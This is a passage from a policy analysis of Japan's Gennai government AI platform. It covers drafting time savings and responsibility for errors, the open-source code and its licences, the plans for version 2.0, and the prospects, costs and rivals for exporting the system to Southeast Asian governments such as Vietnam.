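The time saved also depends on how many drafts are usable. Suppose an official needs an hour to write an answer unaided, and 25 minutes to generate and check one with Gennai. A usable draft then saves 35 minutes. If one draft in four is unusable and the official has to start again, the average saving falls to 20 minutes. If almost six in ten are unusable, there is no saving. These times are illustrative, but the agency could collect real ones during the trial.

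Officials could also spend the time they save on extra work. They already prepare for follow-up questions, and an application that suggests more of them gives officials more answers to write and check. Lawmakers can use AI too, and could send longer lists of questions.

The Diet could remove some of the work without AI. In July 2026 a cross-party group of lawmakers, AIと民主主義に関する超党派勉強会, criticised the Diet's reliance on printed documents, telephone calls and fax machines. Its *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026) argues that parliament, which has demanded higher productivity from the government and businesses, should raise its own.

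### Who is responsible for a mistake?

AiSeek reports that officials remain responsible for policy judgments and the content of answers, and ministers for what they tell the Diet. A minister who gives a false figure therefore has to correct it, whether it came from a model or an official, and cannot reasonably blame the software after approving the text.

Responsibility is harder to assign fairly inside a ministry. A junior official may have had ten minutes to check a draft at one in the morning, under a manager who expected AI to make the work faster. The official would be formally responsible for missing an error, but the manager would have made that oversight much more likely. If ministries want to hold officials responsible for checking drafts, they have to give them enough time to do it.

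A ministry would also need to find out whether a mistake came from an old document, the model or a later edit, since each needs a different remedy. The activity records required by the Gennai Standards should help trace the source. Lawmakers have less information than ministries. The published accounts of the new application mention no duty to tell the Diet when AI has drafted an answer, and Matsumoto disclosed such use in May because Umemura had asked.

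## What would a foreign government get, and what would it have to do itself?

A foreign government can already use part of Gennai for free. On 24 April 2026, shortly before the news of Matsumoto's plan to offer Gennai abroad, the Digital Agency published the code for the website and a few applications under licences that let anyone use it. Anything Japan sold would therefore have to be services, such as running the system, adapting it to another country's laws or training its officials.

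### What the agency has published

The agency started with Amazon's template for the website and added tools for managing teams and applications, a way to connect applications that run elsewhere, monitoring, and the government's standard screen design, according to the guide that accompanies the code (Digital Agency, *GENAI Web (AI Interface)*, 2026).

The release includes far fewer applications than are available to officials in Japan. The Digital Agency's *GENAI AI Applications* (2026) describes three items. One is a working version of Lawsy, the legal research tool, which runs on Google's cloud and takes its legislation from e-Gov, the Japanese government's online law database. The other two are templates for developers, one on Amazon's cloud for applications that search documents and one on Microsoft's for running a language model that the user installs. A government that used everything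 as published would need accounts with three American cloud companies.

Most of the code is under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. The exceptions are files from a joint programme with Amazon that help set up and run the website. They are under the Amazon Software License, which allows their use only with Amazon's services. *Gennai OSS* (Yokota, 2026) advises adopters to check these exceptions before they start. To move the website to a domestic cloud, a government would have to replace these files and rewrite whatever else relies on Amazon's services.

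The MIT License doesn't cover the name. The Digital Agency has separate trademark and brand guidelines for Gennai, so a government that wants to use the name or logo for its own version should ask first.

Maintenance is the weak point, because the agency promises updates only "for the time being" and may stop publishing the code altogether. It accepts reports of serious faults, such as lost data or leaks of personal information, but doesn't promise to fix them. It answers technical questions from companies that plan services for Japanese local governments, but doesn't offer this to foreign governments. It also doesn't accept code from outsiders, so a foreign government that fixed a bug in its own copy might have to reapply the fix each time Japan released a new version. If Japan stopped publishing updates, other governments could keep using their copies, but they would have to find and fix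 security holes themselves.

As of May, the setup instructions for the website were only in Japanese, though the agency planned an English version. By then developers had made 36 public copies of the website's code and 31 of the applications' code on GitHub, where the agency publishes both. Copying takes a few seconds, so these numbers are weak evidence of use. The agency said in its September slides that organisations had already built systems from the code, but didn't name any.

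### What the second release would add

The agency plans to publish version 2.0 around February 2027. It may still change the contents, which the Digital Agency set out in its September slides:

| Part of Gennai | April 2026 | Planned for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes, improved |
| Agent chat | No | Yes |
| Workshop for building software with an agent | No | Yes |
| System for running Gennai for many organisations | No | Yes |
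| Dashboard of usage | No | Yes, without the government's own records |
| Kit for running models on SAKURA internet's cloud | No | Yes, without the models |
| Library for sharing skills | No | Yes, without the skills officials have written |
| Applications | A few | A few, not yet chosen |
| Collection of official documents | No | No |

Version 2.0 would be much more useful to a large government, mainly because of its agents and its system for running Gennai across many organisations. The agency says small users don't need the multi-organisation system, and a ministry that only wants a chat tool for a few hundred people has little reason to wait for version 2.0.

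The agency is withholding the documents because, if it released them, it would have to clear the copyright and then keep updating, replacing and deleting them. The collection has about 360,000 files and 15.5 billion characters, but most of it would be of little use to another country. The skills could be a greater loss, because they contain what Japanese officials have learned about getting agents to do administrative work. But many will describe Japanese procedures, and a foreign official would have to rewrite those almost from scratch.

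### Code, a service or advice

A government could take the free code, use a service that Japan or a Japanese company runs, or get only advice and training. It could also combine these options, for example by running the code itself with Japanese help in the first year.

| | Free code | Service from Japan | Advice and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system? | The foreign government or its contractor | The Digital Agency or a Japanese company | The foreign government |
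| Who pays? | The foreign government | Undecided; the user, Japanese aid or both | Probably Japanese aid, at least at first |
| Who could see the data? | The foreign government and its cloud and model suppliers | The same, plus the Japanese operator | Advisers, if the government shows it to them |
| Who fixes faults? | The foreign government or its contractor | The operator, under a contract | The foreign government |
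| Has a Japanese official proposed it for foreign governments? | Not specifically, but the licences allow it | Not publicly | Yes for AI in general, but not for Gennai |

The last row leaves out Matsumoto's reported plan because the plan could mean any of the three. The agency's other invitations don't clarify which one. Its August briefing on version 2.0 was open to industry, government "and anyone else interested", according to the Digital Agency's *Online Briefing on the Plan for Government AI GENAI Ver. 2.0* (2026). A foreign official could presumably have joined, but the notice doesn't mention foreign governments.

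**The free code** still costs money to run. In mid-July 2025, each weekly user at the Digital Agency made about 12 requests a week. If another government gave 10,000 officials access, a quarter of them used it weekly at the same rate, and each request cost two US cents, the model would cost about $600 a week, or $31,000 a year. A small team of engineers would probably cost more. Agents could raise the model's cost considerably, since a task with 100 steps may need 100 or more calls to the model, and each call can include a lot of text.

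**A service** would save the foreign government most of the technical work. Japan's ministries can already choose to use Gennai as a cloud service run by the Digital Agency, or to build their own system from the free code and take responsibility for it. The software that lets the agency serve many ministries could probably serve a foreign government too.

A foreign government's data would be much harder to protect legally. Direct contracts under Japanese law and storage inside Japan help protect Japanese officials' data (デジタル庁, 2025). The same arrangement would put a foreign government's unpublished drafts under Japanese law and give the Digital Agency control of the encryption keys. A Japanese company could avoid some of these problems by running the system in the customer's country and leaving the keys with the customer. Its engineers might still need access to repair faults, so the contract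 would have to limit that access and require a record of it.

Both sides would also need to agree who deals with which faults. If an official in Hanoi gets no answer from Gennai, the cause could be the ministry's network, the sign-in system, the website, an application or the company that supplies the model. The Digital Agency lists this problem, differing security rules and the question of who pays for the tokens among the difficulties of connecting Gennai to local governments in Japan, and all three would be worse between two countries.

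**Advice and training** have the clearest official backing. *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025), from Japan's foreign ministry (外務省), outlines an AI initiative that three Japanese ministries launched with ASEAN in October 2025. The initiative offers training in developing and running AI, cooperation on safety, and support for models that suit local languages and cultures. It also proposes using programmes that JICA, Japan's aid agency, runs with private companies. Japan proposed the joint statement on AI that it and ASEAN adopted in January 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI initiative* (2026).

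The initiative could pay for help with Gennai, but it predates the export plan, and the Digital Agency was not one of the three ministries. The initiative's aims are also in tension, because it is supposed to make ASEAN countries more independent in AI while helping Japanese companies expand there. Training Vietnamese engineers to run the free code would serve the first aim well, but might leave a Japanese company with nothing to sell.

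A Cabinet Secretariat draft on the digital industries lists ways to create internationally competitive digital products, and one of them is using Government AI, Gennai's parent programme, across the ministries. A separate list covers measures to promote sales abroad, such as training local digital staff and arranging contacts with local companies. The draft suggests that someone in government saw Government AI as a possible source of exports, but it doesn't propose exporting Gennai.

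### What Vietnam would have to change

Vietnam is a good example because its language and legal system differ from Japan's and it has adopted a Japanese government system before, though there are no reports that it has asked for Gennai.

Of the 31 Gennai applications on the Digital Agency's list at the end of May, 13 depend on Japanese laws, official records, writing rules, internal systems or the Japanese–English translator. The other 18 do general work such as chat, transcription, summarising, drawing diagrams and suggesting spreadsheet formulas. Vietnam could use these with a suitable model and translated instructions, but most are also the easiest to find in commercial products.

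**Laws.** Lawsy would need the most careful work. Suppose a Vietnamese official asks whether a company may send a certain notification by email. The answer might be in a National Assembly law, a government decree or a ministry circular, and a later text might have amended any of them. Developers would have to collect all three kinds of document, record which provisions are in force, and link each amendment to the text it changes. They would then build a new index, rewrite the application's instructions and test it on questions that lawyers have already answered.

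Search also works differently in Vietnamese, which puts spaces between syllables instead of words. "Học sinh" means "pupil", but "sinh" alone can mean "to give birth". A simple search that treats the syllables separately could therefore return rules on registering births for a question about schools. Searching by meaning as well as by words would help, but developers would have to test this with real questions.

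Vietnam could load the National Assembly's records into a search tool like Gennai's. The application for drafting answers would need more than new documents, because its steps follow the Diet's routine of answering questions at short notice. The National Assembly usually holds two regular sessions a year, so Vietnamese officials might get more use from a tool for answering letters from the public.

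Japan's experience suggests that collecting official documents would take longer than installing the software. The Digital Agency had to buy back issues of the official gazette from the National Printing Bureau, another public body. It also pays Toppan to obtain rights and turn scanned pages into clean, labelled text. Vietnam would have to do much the same with its own archives. It could start with one ministry's laws and circulars, which would be enough to find out whether officials use the tool.

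**Models.** The Vietnamese government would have to choose a model that writes good official Vietnamese. It could test American, Chinese and Vietnamese models, since Gennai's models can be replaced. If a model got 80% of the answers right, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points on a test of 300 questions with known answers, compared with about 11 on Japan's 50-question test. The government would also need its own contract with a supplier, unless it installed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers.

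**Signing in.** The website supports SAML, a common standard that lets people sign in with their existing work accounts. If Vietnamese ministries have systems that use it, connecting them should be fairly routine. Each ministry would still have to keep its staff list up to date, so that someone who changes jobs loses access to the old office's documents.

**Data and secrecy.** Gennai's limit of Confidentiality Level 2 would not apply in Vietnam, which has its own law on state secrets. The Vietnamese government would have to decide which documents officials may enter into the system and configure it to match. Vietnam's personal data law, in force since January 2026, also regulates transfers abroad. If the government wanted to keep everything inside the country and Amazon had no suitable data centre there, it would have to adapt the website for a Vietnamese provider such as Viettel or FPT.

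**Training.** The Digital Agency's guide for new users has seven chapters. Vietnam could translate the introduction to generative AI and the instructions for using the website, but it would have to replace the chapters on security, prohibited uses and the organisation's duties. Teaching officials to build agents takes far more help. The agency planned to have about 20 advisers for 34 officials at its November workshop. At that ratio, a session for 1,000 officials would need nearly 600 advisers. Vietnam would do better to train a small group thoroughly and have them teach their colleagues.

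Officials never notice most of the parts that a foreign government could reuse with little change. These include the tools for managing teams and permissions, the monitoring, and the rules by which the website exchanges requests and answers with an application. The rules are probably the most valuable part, because they let a ministry build an application on a different cloud and add it to the website through an ordinary menu. A Vietnamese team could replace all the Japanese applications without redesigning the website, although it would have to translate the on-screen text.

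Engineers could probably get the website and a basic chat running within weeks. Lawsy might take many months, and someone would have to keep its laws up to date for as long as officials used it.

### The customs system Japan exported

Japan has exported a government computer system to Southeast Asia before. NACCS, which began in 1978 for air cargo, lets importers, carriers and customs officers exchange declarations electronically. Vietnam and Myanmar both received versions of it through Japanese aid:

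| | Vietnam | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the system | VNACCS | MACCS |
| Japanese grant | About 2.7 billion yen, 2012 | About 4 billion yen, 2014 |
| Start of operation | April 2014 | November 2016 |

NTT Data, which now develops Gennai's platform, built both systems. JICA also ran separate projects in which Japanese customs specialists helped prepare the new procedures and train staff, so Japan spent more than the grants. Vietnam's grant alone was about 60% of the 4.4 billion yen that the Digital Agency received for Government AI in the supplementary budget.

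Vietnam adopted much of the Japanese design. Its traders enter codes such as IDA and IDC for the stages of an import declaration, as traders in Japan do. But Vietnam had to adapt the system to its own tariffs, forms and customs law. It also received a linked database for assessing which shipments are risky. Within a few months of the launch, customs offices across the country were using the system. Myanmar started with the main ports and airport around Yangon and extended the system to Myawaddy, on the Thai border, in 2018.

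Both countries put the systems into daily use, which many aid-funded computer projects never achieve. It is less clear how much they sped up trade. Vietnamese customs reported that the system could handle low-risk declarations within seconds, but goods can still wait for inspections, transport or permits from other ministries.

Both countries still depended on outside help after the launch. Less than ten years later, Vietnamese customs was planning to replace its ageing system. Japan stopped approving new aid projects in Myanmar after the military seized power in 2021. A government that relied on Japanese aid to maintain Gennai would run a similar political risk, although it could keep the free code.

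The customs projects are good evidence that Japan can pay for, adapt and install a government system abroad, and that this takes two years or more. They are much weaker evidence about whether Gennai would be useful there. Customs declarations follow similar rules around the world, and developers can test whether the software calculates the right duty. Gennai's answers vary, and a ministry would have to test them again whenever it changed the model. Traders also had to use the customs system to get their goods across the border, but officials can choose not to use Gennai, and many in Japan don't use it.

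A grant is well suited to one-time expenses, such as buying servers or paying a contractor to build a system. Gennai is free to copy, but model providers charge for every request, and the system needs upkeep as laws, staff and security threats change. An aid project that paid only for installation could leave a ministry with a working website but no budget for model use or upkeep.

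## Would Southeast Asian governments want Gennai?

Some Southeast Asian governments might want parts of Gennai, but few are likely to want the whole system. In meetings with Japan, they have mainly discussed training, help with laws, and AI models in their own languages. Gennai is a website with applications for using models, so it meets a different need. The governments best able to run it already have something similar.

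### What the region has asked for

Prime Minister Takaichi proposed an AI initiative to ASEAN's leaders in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes training, help with laws and national AI strategies, and research on models for local languages. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, was already preparing to offer help with training such models in July 2024, according to The Star's *Japan to help South-East Asia develop AI* (2024).

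The English summary of Takaichi's initiative presents it as cooperation tailored to each country's needs. In the Japanese version, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that Japan should bring ASEAN's growth into its own economy. The ministry's *Japan-ASEAN Relations* reports that many ASEAN countries welcomed the initiative, but a government can welcome an offer of help at a summit without committing to anything.

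In Hanoi on 15 January 2026, digital ministers from Japan and ASEAN agreed to cooperate on AI models that respect the region's languages, cultures and values, on legal frameworks, and on data centres and training (*ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement*, 2026). They also named public administration, alongside healthcare, education and finance, as a field where AI needs particular care.

Neither the initiative nor the joint statement mentions Gennai. Both came months before the newspaper report of Matsumoto's plan, so the omission doesn't mean anyone considered Gennai and rejected it. Gennai's best opening is the statement's promise to exchange experience of using AI and develop new applications together.

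The statement also contains no commitment to depend less on foreign systems, although accounts of the meeting often mention this aim. The aim comes from Yoshimasa Hayashi, the Japanese minister who co-chaired the meeting. According to Tuoi Tre News, he told reporters that many countries wanted a foundation "that avoids excessive reliance on foreign systems". Hayashi had reason to describe the region's worries in a way that suited Japan's offer. But several governments and companies were worried enough to pay for their own models, including SEA-LION in Singapore, ILMU in Malaysia and Sahabat-AI in Indonesia.

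The first project to follow also involved an AI model. Japan signed a memorandum with Cambodia on developing one for Khmer, the national language, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, ASEAN Agree to Cooperate on AI Development* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Visit to the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam* (2026) is vaguer, mentioning only joint minutes on Cambodia's digital economy and society.

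Training is the more practical route for Gennai. In its *ASEAN-Japan Digital Work Plan 2026* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposes adding AI development, security and governance to the courses at a cybersecurity centre that Japan supports for ASEAN. This new phase of the project would run from June 2027 to May 2031, with government officials among the trainees, but the ministry had not settled its budget. A course on building applications with Gennai's free code would fit easily, though the ministry has not proposed one.

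### What officials already use

Singapore's officials have had Pair, a chat tool much like Gennai's, since 2023. Open Government Products, a government software team, built it. By 2025 tens of thousands of the country's roughly 150,000 public officers had used it. Another government tool, AIBots, lets officers make chatbots that answer from their own documents. Both tools have relied on American models, the same compromise Japan has made.

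Malaysia chose a commercial product, Google's Gemini. In 2025 its government announced that 445,000 public officers would get Gemini inside the email and document software they already used. That is almost two and a half times the number of officials in Gennai's trial. As in Japan, the number of officials with access is a poor guide to how many use it.

Vietnam has domestic suppliers for some of this work. Its courts began using a legal research assistant from Viettel, a state-owned telecoms company, in 2022. The assistant is narrower than Gennai, but it covers Vietnamese law, and Vietnam would have to build that coverage from scratch to use Lawsy.

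Indonesian ministries are working with local companies to develop AI tools for particular problems. Azhar's *Indonesian ministries and private sector innovators team up to build AI solutions* describes a six-month programme in 2026 in which ministries supplied the problems and five companies developed solutions. One of them, FiskalLink, is meant to help the finance ministry match central and local budgets. The British Embassy organised the programme with a consultancy, so Britain, like Japan, is trying to help Indonesian officials use AI.

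It is less clear what most officials in Indonesia and Thailand use for everyday writing. Many probably use public chatbots, as office workers elsewhere do when their employer provides nothing better. A ministry whose staff rely on public chatbots could gain a lot from an approved tool with even a few of Gennai's functions.

The region's governments also differ greatly in how ready they are. *The Future of Governance* (Lee, 2026) draws on a comparison by the OECD and the Asian Development Bank in which only 37.5% of Southeast Asian countries had a plan for AI in the public sector. That would be three of the eight countries Lee discusses, which do not include Malaysia. The comparison's digital government scores for the region date from 2023, so some countries may have caught up since.

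### The rival offers

American companies can offer a finished assistant, the model behind it and the cloud it runs on. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to help them export complete packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications, with support such as government loans and guarantees. Japan would struggle to match that with Gennai, which runs mostly on American clouds and models.

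The June 2026 order barring foreign use of two Anthropic models weakened the American offer. A ministry that needs help with minutes and letters could manage without the newest models, but one whose tax or benefits system ran on a model would have more reason to worry about losing access to it.

American companies also offer open-weight models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA is promoting its own, called Nemotron, to Southeast Asian governments. According to an NVIDIA announcement reported by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the police and other security services, is researching two Nemotron models for public safety. Because the agency is still at the research stage and the account comes from NVIDIA, this is better evidence of the company's sales effort than of demand.

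Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. A government can download one, adapt it to its own language and keep using it even if relations with Beijing get worse. In late 2025, AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, released a version built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Much of the ability of a model that people describe as Southeast Asia's own can therefore come from a Chinese model.

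South Korea is a closer rival to Japan. It plans to export its own approach to AI in government under its 2026 AI action plan, according to Lee, and it came first in the OECD's 2025 ranking of digital government. Like Japan, it can present itself as an Asian democracy with experienced officials and no part in the contest between Washington and Beijing.

A government could also build its own system, as Singapore did. This gives it the most freedom but requires engineers whom ministries often struggle to hire and keep.

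| | Gennai's free code | American office assistant | Chinese open-weight model | Own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No licence fee, but engineers, hosting and model use | Usually a fee per user, often negotiable | Usually no fee, but servers and engineers | The most development work |
| Local languages | Depends on the model; the screens need translating | Generally good in major languages, weaker in smaller ones | Varies; developers can train it further | Depends on the model |
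| Control of data | High, except for requests to an outside model | Depends on the contract and the supplier | Very high on the government's own servers | High, except for requests to an outside model |
| Use in government | About 75,000 registered officials in Japan by September 2026 | 445,000 officials due to get access in Malaysia alone | Already the base for some regional models | Tens of thousands of users in Singapore |

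The columns overlap because a government could run a Chinese model inside Gennai. For a ministry with its own servers, this might be the cheapest way to get a capable private assistant, but it would not help Japan's AI industry.

### Is Gennai cheaper?

Whether a government would want Gennai depends mostly on how many officials would use it. Suppose it needs five engineers at $60,000 a year each to adapt and maintain the free code. They would cost $300,000 a year, whether the system serves 1,000 people or 100,000. At the usage assumed earlier for a basic chat, the model would add about $3 a year for each official with access.

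| Officials with access | Total cost a year | Cost per official a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $303,000 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $331,000 | $2.80 |
| 100,000 | $610,000 | $0.50 |

If a commercial assistant cost $10 per official a month, Gennai would be cheaper for organisations with more than about 2,600 officials. A large Indonesian ministry could therefore save money, while a small one in Brunei probably could not. These figures leave out the costs of hosting, training, adding local laws and any heavy use of agents.

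Commercial suppliers can also cut their prices. In August 2025, OpenAI offered its business chatbot to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Southeast Asian governments can't count on the same deal, but the offer showed how little a company may charge to win a government customer. A government should compare costs over several years, because the price may rise once officials depend on the product.

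### Would Gennai make a government more independent?

Japan's most attractive argument is that Gennai offers sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. A government that copies Gennai's code can choose its own model and replace it later, while with an American office assistant the supplier usually makes those choices.

One objection is that buying Gennai would replace one foreign dependence with another. The Digital Agency wants Japan to be able to carry on if a supplier cuts it off. Vietnamese or Indonesian officials could want the same protection against a cutoff by Japan, and a service run from Tokyo would not provide it.

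A government can avoid most of this problem by running the code itself with an open-weight model on its own servers. It would still need chips, which mostly come from American designers, but chips keep working after the sale. The drawback is that upkeep takes engineers, and governments with enough of them to do it well could also build something like Gennai themselves.

Gennai could still save those engineers several months of work. That benefit is much smaller than sovereignty but easier to prove, because they could try the code with a local model before committing to it.

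The choice of model also affects what officials read. Jiji Press warns in Tuoi Tre News that models can influence users because they reflect the languages and values of the countries they come from. Philippine officials would have good reason to test what a Chinese model writes about the South China Sea. Japanese models need the same scrutiny, because the Digital Agency wants them to explain Japan's official positions correctly, and a country that Japan occupied in the Second World War may not want those positions in its own drafts.

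Governments that care about language and values may find Japan's testing method more useful than its models. Malaysia, for example, could have officials compare ILMU with Gemini on real work without knowing which was which, then buy ILMU for the tasks it did well. Malaysia would need its own test questions, written by people who know Malaysian law and official Malay.

### Does it help that a government built it?

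The Digital Agency had to solve problems that a company selling to private offices may overlook. Ministries in the trial have different secrecy rules, and officials sometimes have to explain to the public how they reached a decision. The Gennai Standards, which limit agents and searches for personal information, might be useful even to a government that bought its software elsewhere.

The agency has also shown that it can open Gennai to outside users. After an earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, it offered the system to affected local governments and disaster agencies from 29 July 2026 to help sort and analyse information. The emergency service had ended for most of them by 30 September, according to Japan's Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI will be urgently provided to local governments* (2026). A similar temporary service might appeal to the Philippines or Indonesia after a typhoon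 or earthquake, but it would have to work in Filipino or Indonesian, and an agreement on data would have to be in place before the disaster. The notice does not give figures for how much the Japanese local governments used Gennai.

However, the applications that most distinguish Gennai from a commercial assistant were written for Japanese ministries. In its September slides, the Digital Agency acknowledges that even Japanese local governments need different applications, because they deal with matters such as welfare, local taxes and schools. Southeast Asian ministries could therefore probably use few of Gennai's applications unchanged.

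Supporters of Gennai can fairly answer that the applications are examples, and that each government should write its own. The value would then lie in how Japanese officials and developers work together on small tools for specific jobs. But this makes Gennai more of a method than a product, and a method is hard to sell. A method would, however, suit the "made-to-order" approach that Jiji Press contrasts with the ready-made systems of the United States and China.

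South Korea's experience suggests otherwise. Lee's lessons from a Korean public agency include moving beyond building everything in-house and adding AI to the tools officials already use. Gennai is a separate website, so officials have to leave a document or email to use it, while officials in Malaysia can use Gemini in the same window. That saves only a few seconds each time, but people are more likely to use a tool they see while they work.

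A Southeast Asian government could also object that Japan is still testing Gennai. Nikkei reported in May 2026 that Singapore and Britain had given AI agents to only some of their officials, according to Seo, so Japan may soon know more than most countries about using them widely. For now, though, the testing is a reason to wait, because a government that decided in mid-2027 could look at the trial's results and version 2.0 of the code. It would lose little by waiting unless its officials had no approved tool at all.

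### Reactions in the region

Four searches in English and Japanese found no public reaction to Gennai from a Southeast Asian government or analyst. The searches could easily have missed comments in local languages, and a ministry has little to respond to until Japan publishes an offer.

The closest thing to a regional assessment is *Japan-ASEAN's vision for "Co-Creating" AI*, a Fulcrum article by Angeline Tan (Institute of Strategic and International Studies, Malaysia) and Kei Koga (Nanyang Technological University, Singapore) that predates the newspaper report. Tan and Koga see Japan as potentially a more neutral partner than the United States or China and welcome its help in developing local skills. They also note concerns that some countries may come to depend too much on Chinese technology.

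Tan and Koga describe cooperation with Japan as an imperfect and perhaps temporary buffer against great-power rivalry. They do not expect Japan to make the region independent. Their argument supports joint research and training more strongly than it supports buying Gennai. Whatever the customer thought of Japan, a Japanese system that sends requests to an American model would not be very neutral.

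Japan's promotion of Open RAN suggests that a memorandum on Gennai would be weak evidence that officials were going to use it. Open RAN is a way of building mobile networks from different companies' equipment, and Japan has promoted it in the region partly because it makes switching suppliers easier. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists agreements or joint statements with seven ASEAN countries since 2022, but pilot projects in only three: Thailand, Cambodia and the Philippines. The list doesn't cover ordinary commercial sales, so companies may have sold more than it suggests.

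### Which governments might be interested?

Singapore needs Gennai least, because it has its own tools and the engineers to improve them, though it might still want to share lessons about AI agents with Japan. Malaysia has already given its officials Gemini, so it would have to explain why it was paying for another assistant. It could still use Gennai's code to build a small system that keeps sensitive work on its own servers.

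Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines are better prospects. Their administrations are large, so the cost of engineers would be spread over many users, and they have local companies that could adapt the code. However, those companies may prefer to sell their own products, and a government that wants to build up its AI industry has the same reason to buy from them as Japan has to buy from Japanese companies. Japan would have a better chance if it offered to work with a company such as Vietnam's Viettel instead of competing with it.

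Lee puts Brunei, Cambodia and Laos in a group that should first write national AI plans, train people and build basic digital services. Gennai would not help much with any of these if a ministry's records were still on paper. Cambodia is the most interesting of the three because of the planned Khmer model. Cambodian officials will need a way to use the model once it exists, and a few offices could do so through a simple chat website based on Gennai's code. Japan could add the website to the existing project and see whether people used it before proposing anything larger.
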